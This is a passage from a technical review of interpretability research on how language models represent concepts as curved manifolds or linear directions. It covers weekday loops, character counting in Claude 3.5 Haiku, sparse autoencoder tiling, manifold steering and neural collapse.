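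For weekdays numbered from $d = 0$ (Monday) to $d = 6$ (Sunday), the manifold could be a circle of radius $r$ in the plane of two perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding past tense with strength $a$ along a third direction gives

$$x = \underbrace{r\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right) v_1 + r\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right) v_2}_{\text{weekday}} + \underbrace{a\,v_3}_{\text{past tense}}$$

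The manifold for tense is a straight ray. Under the linear representation hypothesis, every manifold is a straight ray, so each term has the same form as $a\,v_3$.

One could also describe the weekday term as two linear features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, but neither would mean much alone. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same strength along $v_1$ because each is one day from Monday. The two strengths also depend on each other, since their squares always add up to $r^2$, and a sum of directions doesn't include this constraint.

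Bhalla and colleagues use the model for precise analysis and do not claim that networks satisfy it. But in Llama 3.1 8B they found curved arrangements for days, ages and temperatures, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue varying around the bowl.

### Loops for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location, and dog breeds could be parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates depend on each other however one turns the axes. For example, if the first coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 1, the second must be 0, but if the first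 is 0, the second is 1 or −1.

To find such features without knowing in advance what they are, Engels and colleagues used SAEs. An SAE with only two directions for a loop would often need both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is more likely to learn many directions pointing at different parts of the loop, with neighbours at small angles to each other. The search therefore has three steps:

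1. Cluster the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct the representations using only the directions in one cluster.
3. Plot the principal components of the result, or score how independent their coordinates are and how many points fit into a narrow band.

In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this gave loops for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined score. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had loops for days and months. The loops usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was active. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable loops.

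They then tested whether models use the loops, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the loops but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give.

To intervene, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the representation of the starting day to a point on a circle. They moved this point to another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. A circle in the plane from the SAE search worked nearly as well as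 one fitted to the task. At layer 8, using it shifted the balance between the old and new answers by 2.01 logits (the scores from which a model computes probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle.

The model can therefore get the starting day from the circle alone. This doesn't establish that it adds two days by moving two sevenths of the way around the circle. *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) argues that Llama answers such questions with base-10 addition.

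### Between Monday and Tuesday

Drawing a smooth loop through seven points doesn't show that the points in between mean anything. Engels and colleagues noted that weekdays normally cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. When they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the points moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as evidence that the loop follows a continuous notion of time.

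Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but dispute what they mean. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far as clock times did. The model represented clock time, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the loop.

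An intervention supported this. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's representation halfway to its neighbour's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steps of the same size outside the loop, along the direction separating late from early, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

Even when a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation usually stayed close to the angle of one of the two days rather than falling between them. As the odds became more even, it moved towards the centre of the loop, which is why Gupta and colleagues describe the shape as spokes.

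Gupta and colleagues also examined nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that end in a day of the week. The points for a single day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the loop's radius, so some seemed to lie between days. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six. Most of the scatter was a shift that moved all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius and left seven separate clusters.

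The shared shift accounts for about seven-eighths of the scatter, measured in squared distance. This is good evidence for the additive part of the mixture model, because the context and the clock time each add their own term and barely rotate the weekday loop. The evidence for a continuous loop is much weaker. The network seems to have seven positions in a circular order, and the arcs between them come from the curve that researchers fit.

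Gupta and colleagues also moved the representation around the loop at constant speed in layer 2. The representations in later layers changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. This result is harder to interpret, because part of the pattern comes from the output scores for the weekday names, and it isn't clear that low sensitivity reliably marks the regions that real inputs occupy. Weekdays are also a poor test of continuity because they are discrete, and a quantity with many closely spaced values would be a better one.

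### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Character counts are such a quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In the paper's main example, lines are about 50 characters wide, and the current line has 42 characters when the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it has to count characters, although its input tokens don't come with their lengths.

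The model starts counting the characters in a line in its attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the last line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough character count, at about four characters per token, which the head corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads make the switch at different points in the line. The output of each first-layer head lies nearly on a straight line, but the sum of their outputs lies on a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

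Gurnee and colleagues averaged the representations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components hold 95% of their variance. The researchers also used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to find ten features that together cover the curve. Each feature responds to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count increases. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. Reconstructions from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks.

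A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the counts lie on a curve. Another set of probes, one for each count, had a typical error of five characters. The clouds of points for neighbouring counts must therefore overlap, unlike the clusters for weekdays, so the curve has no obvious gaps.

**Finding the end of the line.** The line-break tokens carry a second curve, for the width of the previous line. To compare it with the count, a *boundary head* uses the ordinary machinery of attention, which multiplies two representations by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. A simplified version with circles shows why curvature helps. Put the count $i$ at an angle of $2i$ degrees and the width $k$ at $2k$ degrees, and let the head turn the counts forward by 10 degrees. The dot product is then

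$$\cos\bigl(2^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\bigr)$$

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them. The result would be 2,250 for character 45 of 50 and 9,500 for character 95 of 100, although five characters remain in both cases.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the model's ordinary representation space. Applying the boundary head's matrices produced values close to 1, with each count aligned to a slightly larger width. For comparison, the matrices of a random head in the same layer produced almost no structure.

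A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model has several such heads, each with a different offset, and their outputs add up to a curve on which all these values are distinct.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. If the two are plotted against each other, the cases where the word is too long to fit all lie on one side of a diagonal, so a flat boundary is enough to decide whether to break the line. A boundary fitted to averages ranked a real line break above another token 91% of the time.

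When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the counting subspace from one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Their baseline was a random subspace of the same size. This is a lenient comparison, as it was for the concepts that Kowal and colleagues suppressed in image networks, but damage limited to line breaks is hard to explain unless the subspace is related to line length.

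They also changed the count directly. In the aluminium example, they subtracted the average representation for the true count and added the average for another count, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution worked for the number of remaining characters.

In a third test, the researchers inserted the characters "@@" into the example. These mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code, and some counting heads normally attend to them. With "@@" inserted, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones mostly resembled code and tended to divert the attention of the same heads.

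The study is the most complete account of how a model uses a concept manifold, from the manifold's construction to the model's output. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words of several tokens. They also found the curve only after using the crosscoder's features to decide where to look, and they consider the ten features and the curve two descriptions of the same thing.

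### Why the curve ripples

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but this would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 120, so a small error in the count would matter as much as a large one. A straight line needs only one dimension, but on a line from −1 to 1, 150 evenly spaced points are just 0.013 apart. Transformers repeatedly rescale their representations to a standard length, so lengthening the line would not help much.

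Gurnee and colleagues explain the compromise with 150 points on a circle. Ideally, each point's vector would be similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which is possible in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the waves that go round the circle once and twice. If the ideal similarity is limited to very close neighbours, two points separated by an angle $\varphi$ then have a similarity of

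$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\varphi + 2\cos 2\varphi}{5}$$

| Points apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (150 dimensions) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rippled curve (5 dimensions) | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Plain circle (2 dimensions) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

The second wave ripples the curve out of the plane. With all vectors at length 1, neighbouring points are 0.059 apart on the rippled curve, compared with 0.042 on the plain circle. The ripple also creates some false similarity between distant points, such as 0.20 between points on opposite sides of the circle. This pattern of falling and rising similarity, called ringing, also appeared among the real vectors for character counts. Attention can still work despite ringing because its softmax favours the highest score and suppresses weaker ones.

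The real curve doesn't match the example exactly, because it has two ends and its resolution decreases as the count increases. Even so, replacing its principal components with the same number of waves lost at most 10% of the variance.

### Loops from word statistics

The circle example assumes that neighbours should be similar. For names of days, months and years, the training text already makes neighbours similar. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive loops and curves from this similarity, using the same measure of co-occurrence that Nava and Wyart used to derive trees.

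Take the four seasons, and suppose that this measure is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.25 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Autumn | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are both eigenvectors of this table, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Using them as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which is a loop in calendar order. A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.25 and shifts spring and autumn slightly one way and summer and winter the other. The fourth eigenvector gives all the seasons the same value, so it doesn't affect the shape.

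The loop results from a symmetry. Moving every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged, because co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues prove that for any evenly spaced words on a cycle with this symmetry, the principal components of the word vectors are sine and cosine waves. If co-occurrence also falls exponentially with distance, the waves that complete $n$ cycles have an amplitude proportional to

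$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls. The slowest waves are the largest, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle and later components add the ripples. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so their waves don't fit a whole number of times, and the first two components form an open curve.

The theorem also explains how a linear probe can read a number from a curve by adding up waves to approximate a straight line. On a loop with many points, the first two components recover 61% of the variance in position, four recover 76% and six recover 83%. The squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of components. For places on a map it shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

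Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on word vectors trained on Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In both, the months formed a loop and the years 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. In the word vectors, the curve had kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry is weaker because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about them. For US states, the main components varied slowly across the map, as predicted.

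In another test, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence between every pair of months to the level expected by chance. The months still formed a circle in word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words were not. The researchers explain this with a model in which the time of year influences many words. The model's eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas removing the pairs of months changes only 144 entries of the co-occurrence table.

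The theorem applies only to word vectors, and the match with Gemma is empirical. It also assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. The theory therefore predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size. It also doesn't cover context, which matters for words with more than one meaning, such as "May". "May" distorts the circle in the word vectors, so the researchers left it out when they fitted the plane. In Gemma, a prompt about months resolves the ambiguity, and the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer.

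PCA also produces waves like these from any data that vary smoothly, as in the demonstration that Dyer and Kording discuss. Karkada and colleagues show that in this case the smoothness comes from the text, not the analysis. But the text's statistics alone can produce the circle, so finding one is weak evidence that a model computes with it.

Co-occurrence between words cannot directly explain the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because character counts are not words in the text and the model has to compute them from token lengths. The mathematics is nearly the same as for months, since both explanations start from similarities that depend only on distance and keep the few largest waves. But the similarities between months come from the text, while Gurnee and colleagues attribute those between character counts to the need to tell many values apart in a few dimensions.

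## Whether manifolds or single directions are the better unit

Ten sparse features and one rippled curve both describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line. Researchers disagree about which kind of description should be the basic unit of interpretability. Those who favor directions argue that a few sparse features can describe a curve, and that researchers can find these features without knowing the concept beforehand. Those who favor manifolds argue that this breaks one object into fragments that mean little on their own.

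Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions and compare their drawbacks. Describing a model with features splits it into many small pieces and interactions, which adds what they call a "complexity tax" to the interpretation. Describing it with a curve reduces this complexity but takes more of the researchers' time, and a curve is hard to fit when the concept has no obvious scale. They first tried probing and patching without looking at features, and made little progress. They had been training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

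Directions also make it easier to compare concepts learned by different methods. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labelled concepts and then compute the class from them. Both learn a set of directions and add them up with non-negative weights, so one can check whether a few SAE directions add up to a labelled concept. Curves are harder to compare because each needs its own coordinates.

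But Rocchi and colleagues also report that small changes in an SAE's sparsity, dictionary size or starting values can produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct the representations about equally well. This is a serious weakness, because we would expect different SAEs to find the same directions if those directions were the network's own units.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts could explain some of this instability, since many different sets of directions can cover the same curve. The loop of four seasons shows how. Shift it so that its centre is at (2, 2), which avoids negative strengths. Spring is then at (3, 2), summer at (2, 3), autumn at (1, 2) and winter at (2, 1). An SAE could represent this loop in several ways:

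- In *capture*, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct all four seasons. Both are active every time, and their strengths trace out the loop.
- In *shattering*, the dictionary has four directions, one pointing at each season, and only one is active at a time.
- In *dilution*, it might have eight directions, two for each pair of neighbouring seasons. Four are then active in any season, and no two of the eight reconstruct the loop with the strengths they have.

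Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, in which each direction covers only a region of the manifold. The sparsity penalty encourages tiling for the same reason that it merges "animal" into "bird". For example, representing spring by capture takes a total strength of 5, while a direction pointing straight at spring takes only $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$.

In general, an SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group of at most $k$ directions reconstructs every point on it to within a small error, where $k$ is the number of dimensions that the manifold spans. A circle has $k = 2$, although one angle is enough to give a position on it. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from good reconstruction if $k$ of the dictionary's directions span the right subspace and

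$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k - 1}$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. The limit is 1/3 for the seasons and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the one for character counts. The shattered dictionary fails by a wide margin, since its directions for spring and winter have a cosine of 0.99.

This condition is hard to meet in practice, because a single pair of near-duplicates among tens of thousands of directions violates it. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active directions, while a real SAE chooses them in one quick step. And it assumes that the $k$ directions are in the dictionary, so it doesn't show whether training would put them there.

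To test what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points on four of them. They trained SAEs with 512 directions and varied the limit on how many could be active at once from 3 to 25. Capture scores peaked at a limit of about four. With lower limits, unrelated manifolds shared directions, and with higher limits, many redundant directions were active together.

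The peak at a budget of four active directions can hardly reflect full capture of the manifolds, because four manifolds span between ten and eleven dimensions on average and the budget leaves only one direction for each. Directions that belonged together were easier to identify at budgets of 8 to 16, which are closer to what the geometry requires. Real representations are also probably harder than the benchmark, whose 48 manifolds together need about 126 dimensions and could fit in the 128 available without superposition.

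Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as ages, colours and years. Adding directions kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold spans, which is the pattern of dilution. Individual directions matched poorly between differently trained SAEs, but the SAEs' activations agreed closely on the points of any one manifold.

The results for years are less damaging to the case for directions. Most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. These features are fragments of the curve, but they are also meaningful parts of a date. If Llama does arithmetic in base 10, as *Arithmetic in the wild* argues, a last-digit feature may describe the computation better than a position on a curve does.

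### Putting the fragments back together

If SAEs tile manifolds, researchers need a way to identify which directions belong to the same manifold. Engels and colleagues grouped directions with high cosine similarity when they searched for loops. This method can fail even when the SAE captures a loop perfectly, because the directions for that loop can include (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular and so have a cosine similarity of zero.

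Bhalla and colleagues use activity instead. They record only whether each direction is active ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two directions tend to be active together, given the activity of all the others, and negative if they exclude each other. Captured directions are active together, while shattered ones exclude each other, so large couplings of either sign suggest a common manifold.

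Dilution is harder to detect. The eight directions in the seasons example form 28 pairs. On inputs about seasons, 4 pairs are always active together and 8 never are. The remaining 16 are active together in one season out of four, which is exactly how often they would be if the directions were independent.

Bhalla and colleagues took three Llama features each for colours, days and temperature and tried to recover the three groups. Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. With only nine features, the test can't show whether the Ising model's added complexity is justified.

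The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole SAE. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This partly answers the objection that finding a manifold requires knowing the concept first. But the search still starts from directions, and Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround because features that respond to several things make the signal less clear.

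### Steering along the curve or across it

A group of features might form a neat curve that the network ignores. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, therefore tested whether the shape of the curve affects what a model predicts. (The two studies are not independent, since 13 of the 14 authors of the SAE study also worked on this one.)

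They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar ones about months, letters and ages. They took the representation of the last token at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a curve in three steps:

1. Reduce the representations to 64 principal components.
2. Average the representations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one point for each day, month, letter or age.
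3. Draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through all of these points. The spline is a closed loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For the days, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between two such lists as

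$$d(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\bigl\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\,\bigr\|$$

Suppose the model always gives 0.9 to the correct day and 0.05 to each of its neighbours. The output for Monday is then 0.76 away from the output for Tuesday, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. The small probabilities on neighbouring days arrange the outputs in a loop. The straight-line distance soon reaches its maximum of 1, but the distance along the loop keeps growing with each step.

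Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances between representations with distances along the output curve. They measured the former both along the fitted curve and in a straight line:

| | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation of outputs, along the curve | Deviation of outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
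| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The two columns on the right come from an intervention. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the representation from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's prediction at each step. The deviation measures how far these predictions were from the curve of normal outputs. On average, it was 2.8 times smaller when the representation moved along the curve than when it moved in a straight line.

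Steering along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, for example, made the prediction pass through Wednesday and Thursday. On straight paths, the probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some of these paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single day, month, letter or age.

The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for representations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The path they found bent towards the curve fitted to the representations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the paths scored 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored 0.23 to 0.42. The scale ignores any drift into dimensions that the curve doesn't use, so these scores may overstate the match. Still, this is the best evidence in the study,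 because the researchers searched only for a match to the outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested shapes that the model couldn't have learned from word statistics. They assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The representations of the words formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions horizontally across the grid, and moving along the other shifted them vertically. Each movement left the predictions' position in the other direction nearly unchanged.

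### What the fitted curves build in

Much of the difference between the two kinds of steering follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues drew the paths. Between Tuesday and Friday, the spline passes through the average representations for Wednesday and Thursday, while a straight line misses both. Inserting those averages at a late layer should make the model predict Wednesday and Thursday, whatever the shape of the path between them.

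A closer comparison would use short straight segments from each day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues did something similar with temperatures, ages and colours in the same model. They moved in straight lines between neighbouring averages, and the predictions changed smoothly. Steering may therefore only need to pass through the values in the right order, and the curvature between them may add little. Gupta and colleagues' finding that weekdays form separate clusters also suggests this.

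The interventions also replaced different amounts of the representation. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components, while straight steering replaced the whole representation with an average. Some of the unrelated tokens may have appeared because straight steering removed other information about the prompt.

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are less impressive than they look. A distance along a curve is a sum of steps, so with 91 ages it mostly reflects how many years apart two ages are. Even if the step lengths were random and unrelated in the two spaces, varying by 30% around their average, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.99 between the distances. This effect should be weaker for days and months, because their loops are shorter. A useful null comparison would shuffle the ages in the same way in both spaces before fitting the curves.

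The table's comparison is also a demanding test for straight-line distances between representations, because the output distances are always measured along a curve. A defender of directions could fairly ask how these straight-line distances compare with straight-line distances between outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car rocking its way out of a valley. Distances along the network's two curves, one through its representations and one through its outputs, had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. This match is partly true by definition, because the "output" was a set of probabilities for the car's position, which they calculated from the distances between representations. The decoded frames are better evidence. In them, the car moved smoothly up the hill when the researchers steered along the curve, but blurred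 and then jumped when they steered along the straight path.

Defenders of manifolds can answer part of this criticism. The researchers supplied the order of letters and ages, but they derived the order of days and months from the angles of the points in the first two principal components. The backward search could also have found a straighter path if one had worked equally well. These replies support the claim that the order of the values matters in the model, but they give weaker support for a smooth curve between the values.

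### Arches from random steps

The pictures of curves need the same caution. Dyer and Kording warn that PCA turns smoothly changing data into waves, and a random walk shows how far this can go. Take a point that moves through a space of many dimensions in small random steps, with no concept behind it. For a long walk, the $n$-th principal component holds a share of about

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

of the variance, which gives 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The first traces half a cosine wave over the course of the walk and the second a full one. Because $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A third component would add a twist.

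The first six components of such a walk hold 91% of the variance, compared with 95% for the average activations for each character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Any gradual drift would therefore produce roughly the same twisting curve in a few dimensions, so neither the plot nor the percentage shows that the model has learned an efficient shape.

This objection does not apply to some of the evidence. PCA does not make neighbouring values similar, so randomly reassigning the counts to the points would destroy the order along the curve. If the representations of the days simply drifted through the week, Sunday would be far from Monday, but the days form a closed loop. For character counts, the main evidence is how attention heads align two curves and how interventions affect line breaks, neither of which depends on how a plot looks.

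### One direction for reading, several for comparing

A single direction predicts the same character counts surprisingly well. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's $R^2$ of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters, the same as for the 150 separate probes. The extra dimensions therefore seem to add little for reading the count.

The model's own computation benefits from manifolds. It detects the end of a line by rotating the curve for the character count against the curve for the line width to compare them, which a single direction would not allow. The better unit therefore depends on the purpose. A researcher can use a direction to monitor a quantity, but may need the whole subspace to explain how later layers compute with it.

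Which unit is better also depends on the concept. Most of the known curves represent quantities with an order or a cycle, such as dates, ages, temperatures and counts. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose concepts with well-defined values that appear directly in the output, and they name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as harder cases for future work. Earlier research they cite traced refusal to a single direction, so evidence from concepts like weekdays doesn't establish that curves are the better unit for the concepts that matter most for controlling a model.

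### Features with curved boundaries

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, try to avoid the choice between fragments and hand-fitted curves. An ordinary SAE feature takes one weighted sum of the activations and becomes active when the result is large enough, so its boundary is flat. A feature in a bilinear autoencoder instead adds up squares:

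$$z = \lambda_1 (v_1 \cdot x)^2 + \lambda_2 (v_2 \cdot x)^2 + \dots$$

where the $v_j$ are perpendicular directions and the $\lambda_j$ are learned weights. Put the seasons back on a circle around the origin, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A feature with both weights equal to 1 gives every season a value of exactly 1. One feature thus covers the whole loop, and the position on the loop can be read from the two directions inside it. A sphere would need three directions.

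The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of activations, not the activations themselves. A point and its exact opposite have the same products, so spring and autumn would be indistinguishable on the centred loop. In a real representation, products with other parts of the context may distinguish them.

Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each feature squares a single direction in the first version, combines a small selection of directions in the second, which they call composite, and can combine any number of directions in the third. Reconstruction improved as the features had more freedom, which is expected because each version can do everything a more restricted one can. Still, the gap suggests that single squared directions miss some structure.

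Most composite features needed no more than about five dimensions, and Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that much of the structure is one-dimensional. Without the limit, most features spread over many dimensions, so the number of dimensions per feature depends on the limit as well as on the language model, just as the number of features in an SAE depends on the size of its dictionary.

Dooms and colleagues describe varied features. One places uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol, which fits a continuous manifold. Another, for references to the United States, contains separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.", and a third follows the straight lines of particular years. The researchers selected these examples by hand and did not test whether changing such a feature changes the model's output.

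Dictionaries learned by bilinear autoencoders are still unstable. Across versions trained with different sparsity penalties, individual features agreed by only 15–50%, while the subspace spanned by all the features agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Bhalla and colleagues found the same contrast between SAEs for single manifolds. These results count against treating each learned direction as a unit of the network, but they don't show that the unit is curved, since a flat plane could be just as stable. A small subspace may be the safer unit for now, and the shape of the points inside it is a separate question.

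### Results that would favour each side

Holding out some values would directly test curvature. One could fit the age curve without questions whose answers lie between 40 and 49, then steer to the point where 45 should be. If the model answered 45 there, but not at the corresponding point on a straight line between 39 and 50, the curve would have predicted a value it was not fitted to. If the straight line worked equally well, a few directions would be enough. The same experiment could compare the curve with a few SAE features.

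The case for single directions would be stronger if SAEs with different initializations and dictionary sizes found the same few features for a concept, and if changing those features had predictable effects. The features for character counts come close to meeting these conditions. Gurnee and colleagues found them in dictionaries of several sizes, although some features split according to line width.

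The hardest test for manifolds would be a concept without a known order, such as sycophancy. Suppose an unsupervised method found a curve for it, and moving along the curve made a model's answers gradually more flattering, while moving along the best single direction soon made them incoherent. That would justify the extra work of fitting curves. The work would not be justified if the single direction gave equally good control.

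## Classes represented by prototypes

Curves suit concepts whose values have an order, such as ages or weekdays. An image classifier chooses among classes with no particular order, so one point per class might be enough. The idea of representing a class by a single prototype comes from psychology. From 1971, Eleanor Rosch argued that people treat some members of a category as more central than others (a robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich) and judge new cases by their similarity to a typical member, rather than by checking definitions. Exemplar theory, a rival account, holds that people compare a new case with the individual members they remember.

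The prototype view holds that choosing the class with the nearest mean reproduces the network's decisions, and that the variation around the means is noise. The existence of class means doesn't support this view, because every class has a mean whatever the network has learned. Image classifiers come closest to fitting both parts of the view late in training.

### The geometry of neural collapse

Training often continues after a classifier gets every training image right, because the loss also rewards confidence and can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined the last layer before the class scores during this phase. They found four trends, which they named neural collapse:

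1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so every training image ends up at its class mean.
2. Measured from the average of all the class means (the global mean), the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The weights that compute the score of a class line up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the second and third trends. Put the origin at the global mean, and let $h$ be a representation and $m_c$ the mean of class $c$. The squared distance between them is

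$$\|h - m_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h \cdot m_c + \|m_c\|^2$$

The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because all the means have the same length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product $h \cdot m_c$. The network computes the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, and its weights $w_c$ are now a fixed multiple of $m_c$. If the constants $b_c$ are also equal once the origin has moved, the highest score goes to the class with the nearest mean.

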